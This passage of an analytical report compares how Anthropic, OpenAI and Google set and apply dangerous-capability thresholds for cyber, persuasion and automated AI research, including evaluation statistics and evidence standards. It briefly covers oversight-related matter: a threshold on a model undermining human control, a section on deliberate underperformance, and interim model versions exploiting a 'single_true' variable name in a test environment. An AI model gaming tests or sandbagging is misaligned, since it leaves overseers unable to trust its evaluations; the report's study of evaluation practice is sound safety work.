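The policy changes listed in the August 2026 Risk Report from Anthropic include nothing on cyber attack either.

Cyber capability could still enter Anthropic's policy indirectly. The threshold for automated research mentions weapons development as an example of a dangerous field, and a model that automated research in general might speed up work on cyber weapons. For now, however, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research under that threshold. The company can also discuss other threats, including cyber risk, in its Risk Reports, because the policy's list of threat models is only a minimum. Such a discussion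 could contain valuable evidence, but Anthropic could not report that a model had crossed a cyber threshold, because the policy has none.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

The difference had a practical effect in April 2026, when OpenAI designated GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but Anthropic gave it no cyber designation. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, which were in force that month, had no cyber tier. The model would also have received no cyber designation under version 2.2.

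The institute's test is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Anterola and colleagues consider it the best available public proxy for the autonomous, multi-step abilities in the companies' thresholds, because it measures a whole operation in a reusable environment. They stress that it does not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

A completion rate on this test can exaggerate the difference between two models. A model has to pass every required step, so its chance of finishing is the product of its chances at each one, as with the stages of a biological attack. If it has a 95% chance at each of the 32 steps, given that it passed the earlier ones, its chance of finishing is

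0.95³² ≈ 0.19

At 97% per step, the chance is

0.97³² ≈ 0.38

The second model finishes twice as often, although it is only two percentage points better at each step. The average number of steps completed per run is therefore useful alongside the completion rate.

Chance also matters when there are few runs. Suppose a model's true completion rate is 25% and a tester runs it ten times. The model will finish one run or none about 24% of the time, and four or more about 22% of the time, so a small gap between two models over a few runs is weak evidence about which is better. Two organisations can also publish different completion rates for the same model if they use different numbers of runs, computing budgets or versions of the model.

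The test also leaves out part of an attack. In reality, an attacker can often choose how to get into a network, for example by tricking an employee with a false email (phishing) or by exploiting a flaw in the software. Anterola and colleagues write the chance of getting in as

P(access) = 1 − (1 − P(phishing works)) × (1 − P(exploit works))

An attacker who has a 30% chance of getting in by phishing and a 20% chance by exploiting a flaw will get in 44% of the time by trying both. The simulated network has a fixed way in, which makes models easier to compare but doesn't test how they choose an entry point. A model that was unusually good at deceiving employees would gain no advantage from that skill.

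For these reasons, Mythos Preview's better result does not prove that it was the more dangerous model. OpenAI also based its designation on an overall judgement of the evidence, which one test could not reproduce. But even if the two models were equal, a pooled index of cyber designations would add one for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Mythos Preview, showing a lead for OpenAI that the simulated attack does not support.

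Anthropic limited access to its Mythos models even though it had no cyber threshold to trigger the decision. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to look for weaknesses in their systems. This resembles an idea in version 2.2, which said Anthropic would consider tiered access or phased releases for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic dropped that category in February and was restricting access by April.

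Project Glasswing's results also suggest that the Mythos models had serious cyber capabilities. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the total had a critical or high severity rating. These results seem close to the second example in OpenAI's High threshold, automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, although finding a vulnerability is only the first half of that task.

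These numbers are a poor substitute for a designation. ETV Bharat reports that they come from a survey of some of the partners, who classified their findings in different ways. A count of vulnerabilities also depends on how much software people examined and how many flaws it contained, and it doesn't measure how much of the work the model did without help.

In October 2026, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, and Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks. Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access for the models they already used.

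Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5.5 under these rules on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of cyber operations with several stages. Help Net Security reports the results for five attempts at each of ten challenges:

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the program | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

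The model was the same in every row, and only the safeguards changed. Under Red Team Access, which is meant for professional red teams, its success rate was 68%, almost the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat gives for the model without safeguards. With the safeguards applied to the public, it completed none of the challenges. A model can be highly capable even when access to it is strictly limited, so treating Anthropic's lack of a cyber designation as a sign of weakness would lead to almost the opposite of the right conclusion.

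### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, while Google added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation that September.

OpenAI's main reason was that, in its view, persuasion did not fit the criteria of a framework reserved for severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities, investigate influence operations and prohibit the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying. It supported state laws on identifying AI-generated content.

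Google's threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with the model. The resulting harm must also be "at severe scale". Flynn and colleagues wrote that the threshold put into practice Google's research on how generative AI manipulates people, and that the company would keep working on measuring the risk. Both companies reserve their thresholds for severe harm, but they disagree about whether to count manipulation as a cause.

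OpenAI has a reasonable case for not tracking persuasion. When somebody uses a model to design a weapon, the link between the model and the victims is fairly clear. Persuasion works through many people's decisions, and it is hard to separate the model's influence from that of newspapers, friends and advertising. A gradual change in public opinion also fits poorly with OpenAI's criterion of immediate or irremediable harm, because people can sometimes reverse it.

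The most serious criticism is that OpenAI no longer has to test persuasion at each covered deployment, as it does its Tracked Categories. A ban on political campaigning restricts users but does not commit OpenAI to measuring how persuasive a new model is before release. An influence operation that OpenAI discovers later may already have reached its audience. Some harms, such as violence that follows a manipulated panic, could also be hard to reverse. Google's definition suggests that a company can limit a threshold to severe cases without covering all misleading or persuasive content.

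This criticism is a stronger argument for testing persuasion than for setting a threshold. Under Google's wording, a tester must decide which contexts are high-stakes, how large a change in belief is "substantial" and how much harm would follow. Expected harm is hard to estimate here, as it is for the cyber threshold, but there is less data because changed beliefs have no obvious equivalent of cybercrime losses. OpenAI could have kept measuring persuasion as a research category without claiming to know at what level it becomes dangerous.

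Anthropic has never gone as far as either of them on persuasion. It acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models in a footnote to version 2.2, but did not think the capability was understood well enough to include in its commitments. Version 3.4 has no manipulation threshold either. OpenAI left persuasion out for a different reason, that it did not meet the criteria for severe risk, but both decisions appear as zero in a count of designations.

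### Zeros and blanks

A missing designation can mean that a company tested a model and found it below the threshold, or that the company's policy had no threshold. Only the first is evidence about the model, but the count is zero in both cases.

A simple calculation shows how much information this loses. Suppose that, before any announcement, we think there is a 50% chance that a new model has cyber capabilities at the level of OpenAI's High. Suppose also that a company with such a threshold designates 90% of the models that have reached it and mistakenly designates 5% of those that have not. If the company announces no designation after testing, the chance that the model has the capability falls to

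(0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095

A company with no threshold for a domain never issues a designation there, whatever its model can do. The lack of a designation therefore leaves the chance that the model has the capability at 50%. Entering zero in the index both for this company and for one that has a threshold but issued no designation treats an untested assumption as a test result.

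Leaving the second entry blank would be more accurate. A blank gives no information about what the model can do, but it doesn't lower the company's score. The index builder then has to decide how to handle blanks. Averaging over only the domains a company covers would let it raise its average by dropping a domain in which its models had no designation. Filling a blank with an estimate from outside tests would be more informative, but the index would then measure more than designations.

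Every Anthropic model has a blank in the cyber column, including one that beat a designated model in the institute's simulation. A count therefore underestimates progress at one of the leading companies, and the error grows as Anthropic's models improve. The blanks might matter little if they were spread randomly across strong and weak models.

Changes in which domains a company tracks also affect the trend. If two models released a year apart have identical manipulative abilities, Google might designate only the second because it had no manipulation threshold when the first came out. OpenAI's removal of persuasion has the opposite effect, since a later model could be far more persuasive without adding to the count.

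## AI research automation thresholds and their different speeds

All three companies have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, so a comparison in this domain has no missing entries. It also looks like the most promising domain for an index of progress, because some of its thresholds describe how fast AI itself is improving. The biological and cyber thresholds instead describe harm or what somebody could do with a model.

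The companies also have similar concerns. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than it can identify and mitigate them. Anthropic worries that faster AI progress could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

### The threshold texts

| Test | What meets it | Speed-up required | Compared with | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost | None stated | Its own research staff | Does not apply |
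| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress speeds up, plausibly because of automation | 2 times | Progress without significant help from AI | Defined over a year |
| OpenAI High | The effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | None stated | The same researchers in 2024 | Not stated |
| OpenAI Critical, leading indicator | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | None stated | Human researchers | Does not apply |
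| OpenAI Critical, lagging indicator | A model causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the usual time | 5 times | Progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google acceleration level 1 | Google has used the model to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating" | None stated | "Historical rates" | Not stated |
| Google automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | None stated | Those teams, at about the same cost | Does not apply |

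Anthropic has a single threshold, which it would consider crossed if either of its two tests were met. OpenAI's Critical threshold works the same way, but Google treats acceleration and automation as separate CCLs. If a model took over all of a company's AI research and progress then became ten times faster, Anthropic would report one crossing and Google would report two.

The number five refers to cost in Anthropic's policy and to speed in OpenAI's. Anthropic counts a cost as competitive if it is within a factor of five of what the company pays its researchers. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $4 billion would qualify. They would probably not meet Google's automation level, which requires "approximately comparable" costs.

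Each company also judges a model by its effect on that company's own work. OpenAI defines High by a model's effect on OpenAI's own researchers, so the designation depends on how skilled they already were and how they use the model. Google's acceleration level applies only to a model that Google "has used" to speed up its work. Two companies with identical models could therefore reach different conclusions if only one had reorganised its research around the model.

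### Twelve extra months

The two thresholds with a speed in them can be put on one scale. If one month at the normal rate produces one month of progress, a company that works at *k* times the normal rate for *t* months gains

extra progress = (*k* − 1) × *t* months

If OpenAI's "several months" means three, then:

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 extra months, or 15 months of progress in 3

Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months, or 24 months of progress in 12

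Anterola and colleagues get the same result in an appendix, both for progress that grows by a fixed amount each year and for progress that grows by a fixed percentage. An example from Anthropic's policy shows how the percentage version works. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so that together they improve ninefold. Double the rate of progress then means 9², or 81-fold, in a year. Five times the rate for a quarter of a year means

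9^(5/4) ≈ 15.6

compared with 9^(1/4) ≈ 1.7 at the normal rate. In both cases the company ends up nine times further ahead than it would have been, since 81 ÷ 9 = 9 and 15.6 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 9.

This equality depends on two assumptions. The first is that "several" means three months. Each month at five times the normal rate adds four extra months of progress, so if "several" means six, OpenAI's threshold requires 24 extra months, twice as many as Anthropic's.

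Anterola and colleagues also assume that both companies start from the same normal rate of progress. But OpenAI's baseline is 2024, while the appendix uses 2018 to 2024 for Anthropic, a period taken from older versions of Anthropic's policy. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as the average for the longer period, OpenAI's multiple is 7.5 when measured against that average. Three months at that speed would give (7.5 − 1) × 3 = 19.5 extra months of progress.

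Anthropic's current threshold, revised in July 2026, has no dates. To cross it, progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant AI contributions, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. If progress would have slowed by half without AI but stays constant with it, AI has doubled the expected rate, but the second condition is not met. Anthropic excludes this case because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and there would be no particular reason to expect acceleration.

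OpenAI's High threshold can't be placed on this scale. As Anthropic points out, doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Suppose the assistants double everyone's output, but progress rises only with the square root of output because computing power stays the same. Progress would then be about 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the rate of progress would take four times the output, and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would take 25 times.

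### Different speeds and different dates

Equal extra progress can still come at very different speeds. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, as an example of a generational improvement, and suggests that it might be "sped up to just 4 weeks". That is five times the 2024 rate, which implies that the step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 rate. At the faster speed, three generations would fit into three months. At twice the 2024 rate, each would take ten weeks, which leaves much more time to test one model before the next arrives.

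A company would also cross the thresholds on different dates. The table shows when three hypothetical companies would meet the numerical part alone of each test, with "several months" again taken to mean three. In the table, a company reaches Anthropic's doubling once it has made 24 months of progress in the previous 12.

| Path of progress | Anthropic's doubling | OpenAI's fivefold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
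| Twice the normal rate throughout | After 12 months | Never |
| Five times the normal rate for 3 months, then normal | After 12 months | After 3 months |
| Starts at the normal rate, and the speed doubles every 6 months | After about 11 months | After about 17 months |

In the second row, Anthropic could act much sooner than the table suggests, because its test covers a doubling that it "observe[s] or expect[s]". After three months, the company has already gained 12 extra months of progress, so it can expect 24 months of progress for the year even if the speed immediately returns to normal.

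A company in the first row could run at double speed for ten years, and gain ten extra years of progress, without meeting OpenAI's lagging indicator. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly argues that the indicator is met too late, after about three years' worth of progress has accumulated, and contrasts it with Anthropic's factor of two. A company would make roughly three years of progress in seven months at five times the normal rate. With the gradual acceleration in the third row, it would make more than four years of progress before meeting the indicator, about three of them extra.

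I think this objection is right about the lagging indicator, but OpenAI doesn't have to wait for it.

A superhuman research agent would meet Critical before any acceleration had shown up. OpenAI's framework does not define "superhuman", so nobody outside the company can tell how early that would be. This matters in practice because OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would have to halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards.

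Anterola and colleagues propose using OpenAI's speed, progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months, as a common minimum for the industry. This makes sense as a minimum because a company that reaches it has also secured a doubling of progress for the year, and Google's wording is loose enough to fit. But a company can double its rate of progress without coming near the minimum, so the proposal does not make the existing designations interchangeable.

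### The speed of Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues tested their proposal on Claude Mythos Preview. They used the scores that Anthropic reported in the model's system card for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Their rule requires a gap of at least three months between models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, so they used Claude Opus 4.5 as the earlier model.

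| Period | Scores | Days | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.58 |

The ratio is 43.58 ÷ 16.36 ≈ 2.66. Both gains are 16 points, so this means Anthropic made the same gain in 134 days that had earlier taken it 357 days. The ratio is 3.29 if measured from Opus 4.6.

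Anterola and colleagues took the scores from a PDF, so the scores are slightly imprecise, but this doesn't change the conclusion. Even if every score were off by one point in whichever direction changed the ratio most, the ratio would still be between about 2.1 and 3.4, above Anthropic's multiple and below OpenAI's. It is unclear whether 2.66 counts as "substantially accelerating" under Google's threshold.

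A ratio above two does not meet Anthropic's test, for several reasons, one of which is duration. In 134 days, Anthropic made 357 days of progress at the old rate. If its speed had then returned to normal, the whole year would have contained 588 days of progress, or 1.6 times the baseline. To reach a full doubling, Anthropic would have needed to keep up the faster pace for about another 85 days, or have had good reason to expect that it would.

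The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from the slope between two models. Anthropic's current test also requires a comparison with the company's fastest progress over an extended period. If that progress was faster than about 21.8 points a year, Mythos Preview's rate was less than double it.

Anthropic also requires it to be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Index scores cannot establish either condition. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have accelerated too, and whether the company has suddenly started using more computing power.

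They also argue that faster progress may justify more safeguards whatever its cause, since it brings the other risks closer. Anthropic's requirement that automation cause the speedup is unhelpful for an index of progress. If one company doubles its speed by buying more chips and another does so through automation, both have progressed equally fast, but only the second can cross Anthropic's threshold.

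The calculation also measures only past progress. Anthropic achieved the gain before Mythos Preview was available to help with research, so any acceleration from the model would appear in its successors' scores. The ratio also depends on release dates. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of a TechCrunch report, Anthropic decided to delay the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. If a delay of that length had fallen between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the ratio would have been about 2.03 instead of 2.66, even with the same two models.

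### Speed, level and the missing yardstick

A designation based on speed is a poor measure of how capable a model is. Suppose that a company far behind the leader automates its research and goes from 120 to 140 points in three months, about five times the baseline rate in the Mythos Preview calculation. Meanwhile, the leader goes from 160 to 164, its normal pace. The leader is still 24 points ahead, but only the other company could qualify for the designation. Adding this designation to one for biological weapons would not give a meaningful total, because the first depends on how fast capability is growing and the second on how capable a model is.

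The companies also lack a common way to measure speed. Anthropic's index scores use a different selection of benchmarks from Epoch's public index, so they cannot be compared directly with public scores for OpenAI's or Google's models. OpenAI's framework has no metric for a "generational" improvement, which the forum post also criticizes. The post proposes a halt once an independent body finds that a model has reached a two-month time horizon, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take people two months. This threshold would be clearer, but Anterola and colleagues note that METR's existing time-horizon test has few tasks left that frontier models cannot complete. The test would need much longer tasks to measure a two-month horizon.

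Perplexity, the shared measure that OpenAI proposed in November 2026, has a similar problem. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is from o1 to o3, which were both trained to reason in steps, so perplexity could miss much of the kind of progress that the Critical threshold describes.

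### The companies' own findings

OpenAI's negative findings for o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6 cover this domain, but neither are a guide to newer models. OpenAI has since published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Anthropic has changed the test it used for Opus 4.6. Google's threshold has been more stable. Its acceleration level has the same wording as when the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered machine learning research as one of four risk domains, so findings from that report and later ones are at least based on the same wording.

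Outsiders have few ways to check such findings. Google may use information about its own success in speeding up research, because it considers other groups unlikely to put significantly more effort into doing so. This is reasonable, since Google knows its own research best, but most of the evidence stays inside the company. The forum post similarly objects that self-improvement was the only Tracked Category without an external evaluator in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5.

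## How much evidence each company requires

Tests of dangerous capabilities often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a company needs a rule for doubtful cases. Under a rule-out standard, the company treats a model as over the threshold unless it can show that the model is below it. Under a demonstration standard, it treats the model as below the threshold until it can show that the model has crossed it. The two standards give the same result for very weak and very strong models, but different results for the ones in between.

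Suppose a company applies a designation when the probability that a model has crossed the capability threshold exceeds a limit *a*. Then *a* is low under a rule-out standard and high under a demonstration standard. None of the three policies gives a number for *a*, so outsiders have to infer it from what each company does.

### Three models under two rules

Suppose that three hypothetical models have different chances of exceeding the same threshold, and that two companies agree on those chances.

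| Model | Chance of exceeding the threshold | Company that designates above 10% | Company that designates above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | No designation | No designation |
| B | 30% | Designation | No designation |
| C | 70% | Designation | Designation |

One company makes two designations and the other makes one, although the models and the evidence are identical. The expected number of models that really exceed the threshold is

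0.05 + 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.05

The company with the 10% rule should expect one of its two designations to be wrong (0.70 + 0.30 = 1), but it misses only 0.05 crossings on average. The company with the 50% rule should expect 0.30 wrong designations and 0.35 missed crossings. Its count of one designation is close to the expected 1.05 crossings only by luck. With three models at 30% each, it would make no designations, although the expected number of crossings would be 0.9.

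### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already had an explicit rule-out standard when version 2.2, a minor revision, took effect in May 2025. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. To show this, it had to:

- map the most likely and consequential threats;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
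- try to draw out those skills with the resources of a realistic attacker, using versions of the model without safety training;
- forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

To establish that a model was "far enough" below the threshold, Anthropic had to show that it was unlikely to reach the threshold even after improvements that a moderately resourced group could make, barring surprising advances. A model could therefore be below the threshold and still receive the stronger safeguards. Anthropic expected that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either.

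Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger the rule. Anthropic released it with ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025 because it could not clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed it. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. This is substantial help with planning, but it doesn't show that any of the participants could have built a weapon. Anthropic ruled out the next threshold up, and it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under its baseline ASL-2 protections.

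Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was still in force in February 2026, when the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and acknowledged that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If it had decided it could not, the policy would have required a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models.

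Anthropic therefore used the same written standard in both cases, but growing doubt led to a designation for Opus 4 and not for Opus 4.6. This could be justified if the remaining doubt about Opus 4.6 was smaller, but Anthropic has not stated how much doubt it accepts, so nobody outside the company can check. Its newer Risk Reports discuss whether the company believes it has crossed each threshold, which is a different question from whether it can rule that out.

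### OpenAI's first High designations

OpenAI also began with precautionary designations. On 17 July 2025, it launched ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chose to apply the safeguards for that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

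OpenAI did the same in August for GPT-5's reasoning model. The system card described this model as "near the High threshold" in biology although it had already received the High label, which makes sense if the label is a precaution. OpenAI also tested a version that runs more computation in parallel, partly because the standard version was so close to the threshold.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. It again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. OpenAI later called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model it had "treated as High capability in cybersecurity". The words "treated as" are a useful sign that a designation is precautionary, although headlines tend to omit them.

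### Astra's biological designation

By September 2026, OpenAI was applying different standards to different capabilities of one model, GPT-6 Astra. It designated Astra High in biology as a precaution and Critical in cybersecurity based on working exploits. It found that Astra did not reach High in AI self-improvement.

For biology, OpenAI used four tests of knowledge relevant to laboratory work. It set an "indicative threshold" for each based on human experts' scores.

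| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra's safety training makes it refuse some of the questions, so its ordinary scores can understate what it knows. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound, and by that measure Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds.

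How refusals are counted matters most for the tacit knowledge test. Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60 and 16 refusals. Astra scores 63%, below the threshold, if refusals count as wrong answers, and 90% if they count as correct. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give 38 ÷ 44 ≈ 86% here.

OpenAI also thinks that two of the three tests Astra passed, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated. Without them, Astra would be above the threshold on one of the remaining tests and below it on the other. That would be enough to justify a precaution, but weak evidence that Astra had crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

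To assess whether Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI used four other tests of biological prediction, and Astra missed the indicative threshold on all of them. It scored 0.528 on a test of predicting how well variants of a virus's outer shell would package, below the threshold of 0.600. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.529. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical.

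Low scores can rule out a capability only if the tests measure skills that the capability requires. OpenAI makes this argument for a test about a human protein. The task is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate limited Critical capabilities. But OpenAI says the threshold for that test is difficult to set. It chose the number after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to revise its methods and thresholds.

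### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the first public warning about Astra's cyber capabilities on 7 August 2026. The company had decided the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI still wrote only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, it announced that it believed Astra met the threshold and that Astra was the first model it was designating Critical.

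In February, OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as sufficient for a High designation. In August, the same degree of doubt about Critical led to immediate restrictions, but OpenAI waited another 25 days to make the designation. It may have waited because a mistaken Critical designation is more burdensome, since Critical requires safeguards during development as well as deployment. The delay had little effect on safety because the restrictions were already in place. But if the later tests had ruled out Critical capability, OpenAI would not have made a Critical designation, while a company following its February practice would already have done so.

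The additional evidence included ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspected that prior exposure to old flaws had inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

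The strongest evidence came from attempts on real software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra, which could run up to 64 subagents at once, took 29 hours to break into a browser. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official stable release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

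These results are much closer to a demonstration than anything behind the biological designation, but OpenAI still had to use judgement. Its threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert-led tests OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. The successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

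OpenAI's conclusion seems reasonable, because a model that can break into a current browser and a hardened operating system without guidance can probably break into other systems too. But OpenAI is inferring "many" from a few successes, and a strict reader of the threshold might have waited for more evidence.

### Astra's result in self-improvement

OpenAI tested Astra on 41 bugs that came from its own research experiments and had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. Astra also outperformed Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI noted that this does not show it can run training at the frontier.

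OpenAI seems to want more direct evidence here than in biology, where written questions about laboratory work were enough for a High designation. A decent argument for this is that OpenAI can watch whether Astra speeds up its own research, but it can't watch novices try to make a weapon. If the evidence in biology will always be indirect, a company that waits for a demonstration might not get one until a disaster happens.

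### Google's alert thresholds

Google has an intermediate status, called an alert, between an ordinary negative finding and a declaration that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). An alert is partly a forecast, because Google uses it to warn that later versions of the model could reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

With an alert at 10% and a declaration at 50%, the three hypothetical models would receive one ordinary negative finding, one alert and one CCL. Two thresholds are more informative than one because they separate model B from both A and C, but they also make Google's record harder to combine with the others. If an index counts only CCLs, a Google model in B's position adds nothing to the total, while an OpenAI model with a precautionary designation adds one. If the index also counts alerts, it includes models that Google has specifically not declared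 to be at a CCL.

Google has used this status several times. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its cyber CCL but not the CCL itself. Google thought a revision in the following months might reach the CCL and accelerated its work on mitigations. That August, it reported an alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on reasoning. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro again reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. Google had not declared any CCL reached by then.

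OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, the same month as Google's alert for Deep Think. OpenAI described GPT-5's reasoning model as near its biological threshold and treated it as High. Google found Deep Think close enough to a similar threshold to trigger an alert, but did not declare the CCL reached. The models may differ in capability, but the companies' evidence rules would be enough to produce the different labels.

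Google may also adjust its alert threshold if the rate of progress suggests that the safety buffer has become too small. If progress sped up, Google would want earlier alerts, so a model that would not have triggered one in 2025 might trigger one in 2026 without having changed.

The definition of one of Google's lower Tracked Capability Levels includes a rule-out standard. A model reaches this level when its stealth and situational awareness are high enough that, without further mitigations, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google could therefore be certain that a model had reached the level and still be unsure whether the model could undermine control.

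### Test effort

More testing has opposite effects under the two standards. Suppose that a test catches 90% of models that exceed a threshold, but also gives a positive result for 20% of those that do not. Model B starts with a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold. After a positive result, the chance becomes

(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 66%

After a negative result, it becomes

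(0.30 × 0.10) ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 5%

A company that designates above 10% would already designate B, so the test can only remove that designation. At a company that designates above 50%, B would not yet be designated and the test can only add a designation. Thorough testing therefore tends to reduce the count at a cautious company and increase it at one that waits for stronger evidence. An index builder who sees more designations cannot tell whether the models are stronger or the company has done less work to rule capabilities out.

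The effort put into a test also affects its result. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more capability. Astra took 29 hours to complete its first successful browser attack, so an evaluation that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

Some versions of a model receive no full assessment. Under version 2.2, Anthropic required one when a model's performance improved by at least as much as a fourfold increase in effective training computation would produce, or when six months of improvements in techniques such as prompting had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also ask for one. A smaller improvement could therefore go without a new assessment even if it carried a model across the threshold.

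### Saturated tests and deliberate underperformance

When almost every new model passes a test, passing is weak evidence of how capable a model is. A pass can't demonstrate that the model has crossed a capability threshold, and the company loses one way to rule that out. Under a rule-out standard, saturated tests therefore make a company more likely to designate models, even if the models have barely changed. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used for High in cybersecurity because they were saturated, and has replaced or revised several others.

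A low score can also mislead. OpenAI retired a test in which a model had to pick out the one working protein from five. Some interim versions of the model had worked out that there was only one correct answer, because a variable name in the test environment included "single_true". Astra then scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for Sol. Taken alone, that result would suggest that OpenAI's most capable release had lost an ability its predecessor had.

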